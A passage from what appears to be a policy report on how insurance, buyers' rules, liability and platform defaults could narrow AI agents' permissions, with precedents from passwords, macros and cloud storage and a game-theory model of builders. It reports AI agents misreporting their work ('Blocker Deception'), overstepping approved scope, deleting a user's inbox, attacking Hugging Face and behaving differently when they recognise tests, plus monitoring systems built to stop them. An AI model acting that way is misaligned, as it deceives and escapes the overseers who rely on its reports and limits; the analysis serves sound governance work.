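AIUC's report argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but would first have to cooperate on shared incident data, catastrophe models, standards and monitoring. So far, there is little incident data to share. Leung and colleagues note that none of the specialist products has published a record of how its claims developed, and that as of mid-2026 Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years.

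### Excluding a loss or setting a condition

An exclusion leaves the deployer with the whole loss, which can give it more reason to take care than ordinary insurance does. In the token example, it is worth it for an uninsured firm to spend $3,000 on a narrow token. If the firm buys insurance at a flat price and bears only the first $50,000 of a loss, the token saves it only $900 a year, the same as for a builder with a $50,000 liability cap, and is no longer worth buying.

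But an uninsured firm responds this way only if it knows about the exclusion, recognises that its token is too broad and has $500,000 to lose. Small firms often lack all three. An exclusion also doesn't specify which permission to remove, so a worried firm might stop using agents altogether, or change nothing and hope to avoid a loss.

When cover depends on conditions, the firm knows what to change. Zhu has drafted such conditions, though they are proposals and not insurers' practice. One clause would cover only the agents listed in the policy, using the tools, connections and permissions approved for them. Another would require a person's approval, or an equivalent control, for important payments, outside messages, code releases and credential changes. The customer would also have to tell the insurer about any important change that gave an agent more autonomy or removed an approval step,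 and keep the records needed to investigate a claim.

For a mail assistant, the policy might list a read-only login. A deployer that later wanted the assistant to send replies would have to tell the insurer, which could raise the premium or ask for approval of each message. The deployer would then know about any higher premium or approval requirement when deciding whether to grant the permission. The duty to report changes would also address a weakness of yearly certificates, because it would apply throughout the policy period.

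The same clause could leave the deployer without cover after a loss like PocketOS's. The deployer would not have listed a token that it didn't know the agent could reach, so the insurer could say that the agent had acted outside its approved permissions and refuse to pay. Zhu warns against clauses so narrow that an ordinary software update cancels the cover, and against refusing a claim over a minor departure from the rules.

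A better condition for stray tokens would require the deployer to search the files its agents can read, remove any credentials it finds, and keep backups where the agents can't delete them. The insurer could check each step before the policy began, and the deployer would know what it had to do to keep its cover. An insurer of hosting platforms could also charge a platform less if it made new tokens narrow by default, since that one change would reduce the risk for customers who never read their own policies.

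## Have rules changed software defaults before?

Unsafe software defaults have changed before. California and Britain passed laws against shared passwords in connected devices, and card companies used contracts to make merchants follow guidance like OWASP's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google changed defaults in their own products. Changes to simple settings mostly lasted, but they didn't always reduce harm, because old systems kept their old settings and attackers sometimes found another way in.

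### Laws against shared passwords

Makers of cameras, routers and similar devices often shipped every unit with the same username and password, and many owners never changed them. The operators of Mirai, malicious software that took over such devices, used these factory logins to get in. The security news site Decipher noted when covering California's law that giving each device a unique password would make devices safer, but that few manufacturers did so, partly because of cost.

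California's law, passed in 2018 and in effect since 2020, requires connected devices to have a reasonable security feature. According to Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), a device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if its password is unique to that unit, or if the user must create a new login before first using it. This is a safe harbour rather than a ban on shared default passwords, since a manufacturer could argue that some other protection is reasonable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that private individuals can't sue under the law and that it names no specific penalties.

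Britain's rule, in force since 29 April 2024, is stricter. It bans universal or easily guessable default passwords on consumer devices and binds every business in the supply chain, according to the security company NCC Group. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) lists exemptions for computers, medical devices, electric car chargers and certain smart meters.

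These rules add little work for users, who read a password off a label or make one up during setup. The device then works as it did before. Schneier (2024) argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* that such a law benefits people everywhere. That makes sense if a manufacturer would save almost nothing by building a less secure version for other countries.

The effect on attacks is less clear. Lewis Silkin (2024), another law firm, cites a test by the consumer group Which? that recorded 2,684 attempts in a week to guess weak default passwords on five devices. The test shows why Britain wanted the rule, but it didn't measure whether attacks succeeded less often afterwards. The rule also applies only when a device is sold, so a camera bought in 2019 may still have its factory password.

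### The payment card rule

For years, requirement 6.5 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covered common coding flaws. Bartels (2017), in *PCI Requirement 6.5*, explains that merchants had to train their developers at least once a year and follow secure coding guidelines. Out-Law News, a legal news service, mentions OWASP's top ten as an example of such guidelines. Requirement 6.6 let merchants choose between reviewing their applications' code and installing a firewall to filter requests to those applications, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008).

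These duties took merchants time and money but didn't change a default in any product. Stanford University, for example, requires developers who work on its card payment services to take the yearly training and submit a checklist to show what they know. A completed checklist doesn't show that their code is free of flaws. A merchant that chose the firewall could also leave a flaw in the application and rely on the firewall to stop every attack on it.

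Hannaford, an American supermarket chain, passed its PCI audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to hackers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud. One breach can't show how well the rule worked overall. The persistence of injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command, is more worrying. They came first in OWASP's 2010 list, which NetSPI's *Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements* recommends as a guide for reviewers. They were still first among the coding flaws in the 2018 version of requirement 6.5, as reproduced in Perforce's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Requirement Enforcement*. A place on a list doesn't measure how common a flaw is, and the number per application may have fallen. But the card industry evidently still thought developers needed to be told to prevent SQL injection, even though they had known how for years.

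This is difficult partly because a developer has to apply the fix to every database query in the application, and one careless query is enough to let an attacker in. A database library that automatically kept commands and data apart would make safe queries the easiest ones to write. But the card rule addressed merchants, few of whom write database libraries.

### Microsoft's block on macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Attackers email documents with malicious macros and persuade people to run them. Office used to disable macros by default, but users could turn them on with one click of an "Enable Content" button. Organisations could already turn on a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet, and Microsoft recommended it.

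In 2022 Microsoft began making that block the default on Windows. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how the block works. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to downloads and email attachments. When someone opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office displays a warning without the button. To run the macros, the user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock". An organisation can also exempt trusted folders, or macros signed by a publisher it trusts.

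This change caused more trouble for users than a unique password does. Companies that relied on macros had to find them, then sign them, move them or ask suppliers to do so. Office could block a file on a company's own network if someone opened it through the server's numerical address. Microsoft withdrew the change "based on feedback" and restarted it on 27 July 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. The change reached the slowest of the main release channels in January 2023, and Microsoft Project only in August 2024.

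The best-known figures on its effect come from the security vendor Proofpoint, whose *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros in the email campaigns it analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives the underlying counts for VBA macros, the main kind, which fell from just under 70 campaigns to about 21.

These numbers don't measure the default's effect once most users had it, because they end a month before the main rollout. When the counts end, only users of a preview version had the VBA block. Attackers may already have been preparing for the change, which Microsoft had announced in February. The counts also depend heavily on a few large criminal groups, and one group's activity probably caused a brief rise in March 2022.

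Over the same months, campaigns that used container files (such as disk images and compressed archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Some of these files delivered malware without a macro, while others contained an ordinary macro document. Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet, but not the document inside, so the user got the old warning with its one-click button. Wixey, of the security company Sophos, describes a similar shift after the rollout. Microsoft's default made one method of attack harder, but at least some attackers switched to others.

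### Public access to cloud storage

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. AWS's *Heads-Up* says that buckets had always been private by default. Problems arose when an owner later made one public by mistake. In April 2023 Amazon also began blocking public access to every new bucket by default, so S3 rejects any later attempt to make one public. An owner who wants a public bucket must first remove the block, which requires a separate permission.

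AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) says that buckets created through Amazon's web console had come with this block on public access since 2018. The change extended it to buckets created by scripts and other software. Amazon gave almost four months' notice, and the rollout took about three weeks, according to the dates in AWS (2023). Amazon expected most applications to need no public access. Owners of the rest had to edit their scripts.

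Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that, among the monitoring company's customers, the share of S3 buckets covered by a block on public access rose from 73% to 79% in the year to September 2024. But the share that was actually public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Amazon had not changed the settings on existing buckets, and some buckets are public on purpose, for instance to hold a website's images. Tafani-Dereeper, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that adoption of such blocks was levelling off by 2025, and that public storage was still leaking medical and financial records.

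Microsoft's Azure made a similar change for storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of Azure containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6%. Datadog links this to the new default, but new containers alone are unlikely to explain it. Even if every new container were private, the total number of containers would have had to nearly double in a year to lower the public share that much. Some owners probably also made old containers private, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

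Another Datadog measurement shows how long old settings last. Amazon offers a safer way for a virtual machine to fetch its credentials, and owners can require it. Among machines launched in the two weeks before the measurement, 42% required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Yet 70% of all machines had used only the safer method during those two weeks, so many owners could have required it without breaking anything but had not.

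Many customers keep broad defaults too. In 2024, 33% of Google Cloud's virtual machines had sensitive permissions over their project because they used the default account with broad access. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using Azure's AI services kept the long-lived keys that Azure creates by default. These customers could all have chosen something narrower, which is good evidence that changing the default affects more people than adding an option does.

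### Android's permission prompts

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or not install the app. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. They tested 940 apps and found that about a third requested at least one unnecessary permission.

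More than half of the over-privileged apps had only one extra permission, and 6% had more than four. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but lacked the information to do it. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for 78 functions, while the researchers' tests found 1,259 functions that required permissions. Developers guessed or asked on message boards, and sometimes added a permission just to get the app to work. A developer choosing a token for an agent from a confusing menu is in much the same position.

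Users were a poor check on these mistakes. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 people online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when the permissions list had led them to cancel an installation.

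In 2015 Google began moving Android's more sensitive permissions to prompts that appear while the app is running. A request for location makes more sense when someone has just looked up directions, and refusing it no longer means giving up the whole app. The studies by Felt and colleagues came before this change, so they can't show how much it helped. The change still relies on people to read the prompts, and testers in Anthropic's experiment read them less carefully as they saw more of them. But an Android app usually asks once for each kind of access, while a coding agent may ask dozens of times in a session.

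### What the lasting defaults had in common

The defaults that lasted were simple enough to state in one line. A device must not share its password with other devices, and a new bucket must not become public while the block is on. A buyer or regulator can test either rule on the product itself. The card rule required merchants to address common coding vulnerabilities, and an auditor could check compliance only indirectly, through training records and code samples.

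Someone also had the power to make the change everywhere at once. Britain's law applies to every business that sells the devices there, and Amazon controls the settings of every new bucket. This power isn't enough on its own. Card companies had it over merchants, but they used it to demand training and reviews, so the result still depended on thousands of developers.

Most users lost little or nothing from these changes. The macro block was the most disruptive, and it was the one Microsoft temporarily withdrew. Insurers' demands for multi-factor login also fit this pattern.

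How easily people can override a default also matters. Office's old warning had the unlocking button right beside it, and Android's installation screen prompted people to accept everything and continue. Removing Amazon's block or unblocking a macro takes a separate step, which is harder to do by reflex, but people with a good reason can still do it.

These are well-known cases, and people tend to remember defaults that changed better than attempts that failed. The cases suggest which changes are easier to make, but they can't show that a rule meeting all these conditions will succeed.

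### Which agent permissions fit

Some limits on agents' permissions meet the same conditions, while others fail at least one of them:

| Possible default | Can one line state it? | Who could impose it widely? | What would users lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login that can delete data can't delete its backups | Yes | A hosting platform | Almost nothing |
| A new token covers one project, not the whole account | Yes | A hosting platform | Some time, when work spans several projects |
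| A payment to a new recipient needs a person's approval | Yes | A bank or payment network | Some time on first payments |
| A mail assistant can read mail but not send it | Yes | A mail service | Nothing for summaries, but a lot for replies |
| A coding agent asks before every shell command | Yes | Each builder, for its own product | Much of the agent's speed |
| An agent has only the access its current task needs | No | Nobody yet | Work that stops when the limits are wrong |

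The limits on backups, tokens and payments fit best. A platform or bank can enforce them without knowing which agent is calling, or whether the caller is an agent at all. A rule protecting backups would have applied at PocketOS even though nobody had meant to give the agent that token. A law like Britain's could set the default for all hosting platforms, which no single platform can do. A payment network could put the approval rule in its contracts and check each payment itself instead of asking merchants for training records.

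A limit on sending mail suits only some assistants, because others have to send replies. A mail service could still make sending a separate permission, so that people who only want summaries don't grant it by accident.

Asking before every shell command resembles Office's old macro warning, because people need the feature often and can approve it with one click. Microsoft's solution was to block macros only in files that came from outside. An agent could similarly lose its permission to publish or send once it had read outside text, which is close to the ceiling in elastic least privilege. This approach would share the weakness that attackers exploited with disk images, because an agent reading an internal file may be unable to tell that another agent copied the text from an outsider.

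Old tokens pose the same problem as old buckets. If a platform narrows only new tokens, an agent can still find and use a broad one created years ago. Datadog's 2026 figures show that the share of Amazon cloud users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The platform would also have to give existing tokens an expiry date, which would break some customers' scripts and burden users more than the new default would.

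## Would the levers hold against less cautious builders?

A builder that narrows its agent's permissions usually makes the agent a little slower or less capable, and has to worry about rivals that keep theirs broad. Guidance, buyers' rules, insurance and liability can all make broad permissions more expensive. Whether that is enough to make builders narrow them depends on what their rivals do and whether those rivals bear the same costs.

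### Two builders with the same costs

In a hypothetical market, two firms with competing agents must each choose between narrow and broad permissions. The scores are invented and measure each firm's profit relative to what it would earn if both stayed narrow, so each scores 0 in that case. If only one goes broad, its agent stops less often and wins customers, so the firm gains 5. The other firm loses 10 because it loses sales and has to cut prices to keep its remaining customers. If both go broad, neither has an advantage.

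Going broad also costs a firm c, which is the total of the damages it expects to pay, its extra insurance premiums and the contracts it loses. One firm's score is therefore:

| | Rival stays narrow | Rival goes broad |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays narrow | 0 | −10 |
| Firm goes broad | 5 − c | −c |

If c is 4, a firm does better by going broad whatever its rival does. It scores 1 instead of 0 against a narrow rival, and loses 4 instead of 10 against a broad one. Both firms therefore go broad and lose 4 each, although both would have scored 0 if they had stayed narrow. Liability and premiums cost them money without changing what they sell.

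If c is 12, a firm does better by staying narrow whatever its rival does. It would lose 7 by going broad against a narrow rival. Against a broad rival, it would lose 12 by going broad and 10 by staying narrow.

If c is 8, each firm does best by copying its rival. A firm that goes broad against a narrow rival loses 3, so both can stay narrow indefinitely. Two firms that are already broad can also get stuck there, because each loses 8 by staying broad and would lose 10 by switching to narrow alone. If a firm thinks its rival will go broad with probability p, its expected score is −10p if it stays narrow and 5(1 − p) − 8 if it goes broad. Staying narrow is better as long as p is below 0.6. If c were 6, p would have to be below 0.2.

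In this middle range, a firm's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its own costs. A published default or a certificate can help keep permissions narrow just by showing each firm what the other is doing.

### A rival with nothing to lose

Now suppose one of the firms is judgment-proof. It has no assets worth suing for, carries no insurance and has no customers who ask about permissions, so its c is 0. It chooses broad permissions whatever the other firm does.

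The careful firm's c is still 8. Its rival will certainly be broad, so the careful firm loses 10 by staying narrow and 8 by going broad. It therefore goes broad too, although two firms with a c of 8 might both have stayed narrow for years.

Buyers' rules can keep the careful firm's permissions narrow. If going broad also loses it contracts worth 3, its loss from going broad rises from 8 to 11, so it stays narrow and loses 10. That is 2 more than it would have lost without the rule, which gives it a reason to lobby against the rule or leave the market. The firm does better if buyers who insist on narrow permissions bring it business worth 3 that the rival would otherwise have won. It then loses only 7 by staying narrow, compared with 8 by going broad, so it stays narrow without an extra penalty.

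Neither version changes what the careless firm does. Even if the buyers' rule cost that firm 3 as well, it would still gain 2 by going broad against a narrow competitor. It would stay narrow only if going broad cost it more than 5.

### What the numbers leave out

The example treats each firm's choice as final, but firms can watch each other and respond. Suppose c is 4 and the rival would copy a broad default after three months. The first firm to go broad would earn at a yearly rate of 1 for three months and lose at a yearly rate of 4 for the other nine, ending the year at −2.75. A firm that looked ahead would stay narrow, provided it trusted its rival not to move first. This deterrent works best with a few large firms whose defaults everyone can see, and badly with hundreds of small ones.

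Timing can also weaken the levers. A builder gains customers at once but may not pay damages for years. If a startup with a c of 8 thinks it has only an even chance of still existing when the claims arrive, it will treat its cost as 4 and choose broad permissions.

The cost of going broad, c, may fall as more firms do it, since courts give some weight to common practice, and it may jump after a bad accident. The penalty for staying narrow can also change. If an automatic reviewer made a narrow agent less annoying to use and cut that penalty from 10 to 6, the careful firm with a c of 8 would stay narrow even when competing with the judgment-proof rival.

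Real builders can also offer both, selling businesses an agent with strict settings and giving everyone else a looser one. The scores include only the builders' profits. When both builders choose broad permissions, deployers and strangers may lose far more than the builders do.

### Coding and browser agents

Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August 2026 loosened the defaults for people who read every prompt and tightened them for people who had turned the checks off. Anthropic's stated reasons were approval fatigue and the number of people bypassing checks. It did not cite a demand from an insurer or a regulator.

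Other builders have moved in a similar direction. Cursor has an automatic review mode. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Respecting Auto-Review", which suggests that OpenAI's agents also work under an automatic reviewer. In September 2026 OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. It said that this took significant computing power, an expense it would have avoided if it cared only about undercutting its rivals.

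This is some evidence that builders aren't racing to remove every limit. But adding a reviewer or a monitor doesn't change the agent's tools or credentials.

Browser agents differ in where they run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes an agent, launched in July 2025, that works in a remote browser and has a terminal with limited network access. It reaches services such as Google Drive through OpenAI's connectors. Perplexity's Assistant works in the user's own browser, through the user's accounts on sites such as Amazon. A remote browser keeps the agent away from the files and tokens on the user's computer, but the agent can still use any account the user signs in to in that browser.

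The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity may lead builders to run agents on the user's machine, where the agents usually have more to misuse.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, comes closer to the judgment-proof rival. People run it on their own computers to manage email, keep calendars and check in for flights. Tom's Hardware reports in *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* that it requires broad access to the user's files and can communicate externally. If it also reads messages from strangers, it combines the three elements that elastic least privilege forbids in one session. It also deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

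A free project like this has no customer contracts to lose and no obvious need for liability insurance. Somebody who lost their files would also struggle to recover much in damages from volunteer developers.

OpenClaw spread especially fast in China. The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* describes people aged about 60 queuing in Shanghai at events run by companies such as Tencent, where technicians installed the agent on their computers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax all launched compatible tools. These are large companies that people can sue and governments can regulate. If they copied OpenClaw's permissions, they would be an example of careful firms following a careless rival. But the launches show only that they wanted its users, because a compatible tool need not ask for the same access.

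In March 2026 Chinese authorities told government agencies and state enterprises, including some of the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some notices extended the ban to personal phones on company networks, and others allowed the agent with prior approval. Many agencies told staff who had already installed it to report this to their superiors for security checks and possible removal of the software.

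China's national vulnerability database also told people who kept using OpenClaw to grant it minimum permissions and limit its exposure to the internet. The guidance prohibited using administrator accounts during deployment, using add-on "skill packs" that require passwords, and switching off audit logs. It warned that connecting OpenClaw to a messaging app could give the agent excessive power to read, write and delete files. The rules on administrator accounts and logs are more precise than "minimum permissions", and an employer could check whether they were followed.

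These restrictions affected the builders indirectly. Tencent's shares lost most of their earlier gains after the news, and MiniMax's fell too, but a short-lived fall is weak evidence of lasting harm. Meanwhile, other parts of the Chinese government were paying firms to build on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district had proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology extraordinarily quickly, but that people were adopting agents even faster.

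In November, Perry (2026) was still warning companies about this risk in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*. Banning OpenClaw on office computers can remove it from one workplace, but a ban doesn't give its other users narrower default permissions.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the strongest evidence that a leading builder will give up an advantage for the sake of control. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "model laziness". OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026.

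OpenAI cancelled the release of a model because it fell short of the company's standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes went ahead without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. She described a trade-off between a model that respects its boundaries and one that keeps working when a task gets hard.

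OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with a lighter model called Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. An October release would have come 17 to 47 days earlier, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Losing weeks of sales of a better product was a real loss, but a much smaller one than accepting a more restricted agent year after year.

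The successor also seems to have improved on at most one of the two faults. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. OpenAI may therefore have returned the scope problem to its earlier level, though a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show how much better the new model is than the one OpenAI shelved. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which resembles the other fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI says it is investigating the cause.

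Outsiders should also be cautious about the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tests whether agents exceed their permissions or bypass explicit denials, but acknowledges that recognising a test can distort the results in either direction. In one study, some models often tried to work out what a test was checking, and those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models even if the exact rates they produce are unreliable.

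It is unclear how much the four levers influenced OpenAI's decision. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Any of these could have discouraged a release, but Jain gave safety as the reason. The decision also concerned how a model behaves, not what it can access. If a customer gives a model an administrator's token, it might still cause a disaster on the rare occasion that it exceeds its scope.

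OpenAI narrowed access for its own agents. Bloomberg reports that it paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Because OpenAI was both builder and deployer, it controlled every permission and would have had to answer for the next break-in. It therefore had a much stronger reason to narrow permissions than a builder has when a customer bears the loss.

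One default for customers also became stricter. GPT-6.2 refuses more of the riskier requests for cybersecurity help, and OpenAI admits that this makes it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some permitted work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* presents the same launch as a loosening, because OpenAI had put on general sale models with capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. Both descriptions can be right, since anyone can now buy the more capable model, but only a small approved group gets the version that refuses less. The stricter default limits use rather than access, but builders could handle permissions the same way, with a narrow default for everyone and broader access for customers who show that they need it.

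### Does competition favour broad agents or controlled ones?

People who expect competition to weaken the levers can point out that a broad agent's advantages are visible in its first demonstration, while the harm is rare and often falls on someone else. Many Claude Code users showed what they prefer by bypassing permission checks. Builders also advertise the work an agent finishes and what it costs. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra with claims about professional tasks and cost per task, and cut the model's price to developers by 20%.

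On this view, the levers can weaken over time. A federal contract clause was softened after sellers objected, and California's legislators removed the legal protection that would have rewarded developers for certification. If most builders ship agents with broad permissions, a court may find it harder to call any one builder careless. A buyer that demands narrow permissions may get less work out of its agents than its competitors do. A single builder outside the levers' reach is enough to put pressure on all the others.

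The opposing view is that business customers give even less cautious builders a reason to make their agents controllable. Bloomberg describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for a broader mix of these customers. Liability caps usually prevent a business that loses its production database from recovering the loss from the builder, so it has a strong reason to want an agent it can control. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model's documents follow the user's directions more closely, which is a claim about control as well as quality. Cursor and Fin went through AIUC-1 audits that no law required. Railway made deletions reversible for everyone after one customer complained publicly, and used the incident to advertise its safeguards.

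Some buyers refuse uncontrolled agents. A builder that wants the Chinese state banks as customers can't offer them an agent like OpenClaw, so there is a market for something narrower. Some business leaders also want stronger rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group of them, the Leadership Now Project, has called for mandatory incident reporting and AI liability rules.

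The second view is persuasive about what large organisations can buy, but less so about defaults. A business that pays for control gets an administrator's settings page and perhaps an audit report, and the builder can supply both without changing its plans for individuals. OpenAI also shelved its model after months of embarrassing incidents, when customers and legislators were paying close attention. If nothing goes badly wrong for two years, fewer buyers may ask about permissions, and speed will count for more. Competition therefore seems likely to produce controllable agents for organisations that ask for them and looser ones for people working on their own computers, and employees bring some of those looser agents to work.

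### When nobody can reach the builder

Each lever has different limits against less cautious builders. Guidance is available to every builder, but no one has to follow it. A buyer can impose conditions on a foreign builder that wants the sale, but an open-source project may have no seller to sign a contract. An insurer can't impose conditions on a developer who buys no policy. A court may have no practical way to collect damages from a developer abroad, or to identify an anonymous one.

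Each lever may still affect someone connected to the agent. Under the EU's new product rules, a company that puts a free tool into a commercial product can be liable for it, and an importer can be liable for a foreign manufacturer's product. An insurer can ask the deployer which open-source agents its staff run. The hardest case is a person who writes an agent at home and runs it on their own accounts. Before any harm occurs, almost nothing applies to that person except guidance and the limits set by the services the agent connects to.

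**Platforms** can apply the same limits to Claude Code, OpenClaw and a homemade script. In the two-builder example, these limits make going broad less advantageous, because a broad agent can do less with its permissions. Suppose they cut the gain from going broad alone from 5 to 2, and the loss from staying narrow from 10 to 4. The careful firm with a c of 8 now stays narrow even against a judgment-proof rival, without help from buyers. The rival still goes broad, but its agent has less power than before.

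Platforms have rivals too, and a host with strict tokens may lose developers to one whose tokens work everywhere. But moving a live database is difficult, so a host probably loses fewer customers over awkward tokens than an agent builder does over awkward prompts. A platform may also profit from agents with broad permissions. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu supplied cloud services for OpenClaw, so they had a reason to make it easy to connect.

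A website can't single out an agent that works through the user's own login, and the Perplexity ruling makes it harder to use computer-access law against such an agent. The website can still require everyone to confirm dangerous actions, though this inconveniences people as well as agents. The confirmation has to happen somewhere the agent can't act, such as on the user's phone, because otherwise the agent could click through it.

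No online platform can prevent OpenClaw from deleting photographs stored only on its owner's laptop. That would take a limit in the laptop's operating system, whose maker could require separate consent before a program touches files outside its own folder. Android's permission prompts work similarly, and as on Android, people would approve requests without reading them.

**Payment networks** are well placed to limit harmful payments, because an agent that pays through a bank depends on the bank's systems, whoever built the agent and wherever they are. A bank can hold the first payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it on another device, and a network can require its member banks to do this. The bank also needs a limit on total payments, since an attacker can split a large sum into small ones. These controls don't prevent an agent from leaking mail or deleting records, and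 an agent that pays in cryptocurrency may avoid banks altogether.

**Deployers** can restrict an agent even when the builder and the platform won't. Under the Chinese notices, agencies and banks could bar OpenClaw without its developers' cooperation because they controlled their own office computers and networks. A deployer that wants the agent's help can instead run it on a separate machine, with a read-only login and no stored tokens. This takes staff who know how to set it up, which a bank has but a small car-rental company usually doesn't.

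### Federal override of state law

Most liability law in the United States is state law, so Congress could weaken the liability lever by overriding state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the main attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

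President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

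Federal opposition has affected state laws even without a court ruling or a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Other factors may have contributed to both outcomes.

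Proposals in Congress have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves the prospects of her version, but she has not released its full text.

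Even the July version would probably have changed little in the liability rules that affect an agent's permissions. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. It would not cover a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model. The bill also preserves laws of general application, such as negligence and contract law, and state rules for deployers and users. California's AB 316, which prevents a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, doesn't concern transparency, audits or incident reporting, so it would probably stand. California's audit scheme is at more risk because it concerns outside audits, but it is voluntary and so may not count as a duty.

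Supporters of a single national rule are reasonably concerned about the cost of complying with different state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that conflicting state requirements weigh most on small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If 50 states each defined narrow permissions differently, a small builder might struggle to comply with all of them. Doug Fiefia, the legislator behind the Utah bill, answered that states can test different approaches, and said a three-year override would last "a lifetime in AI."

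A broader override could weaken the liability lever more. If Congress barred state claims over AI without replacing them with a federal claim, a builder's expected damages would fall, and so would the cost of giving agents broad permissions. The FRONTIER Act doesn't do this, and it would leave states free to set conditions on the agents they buy.
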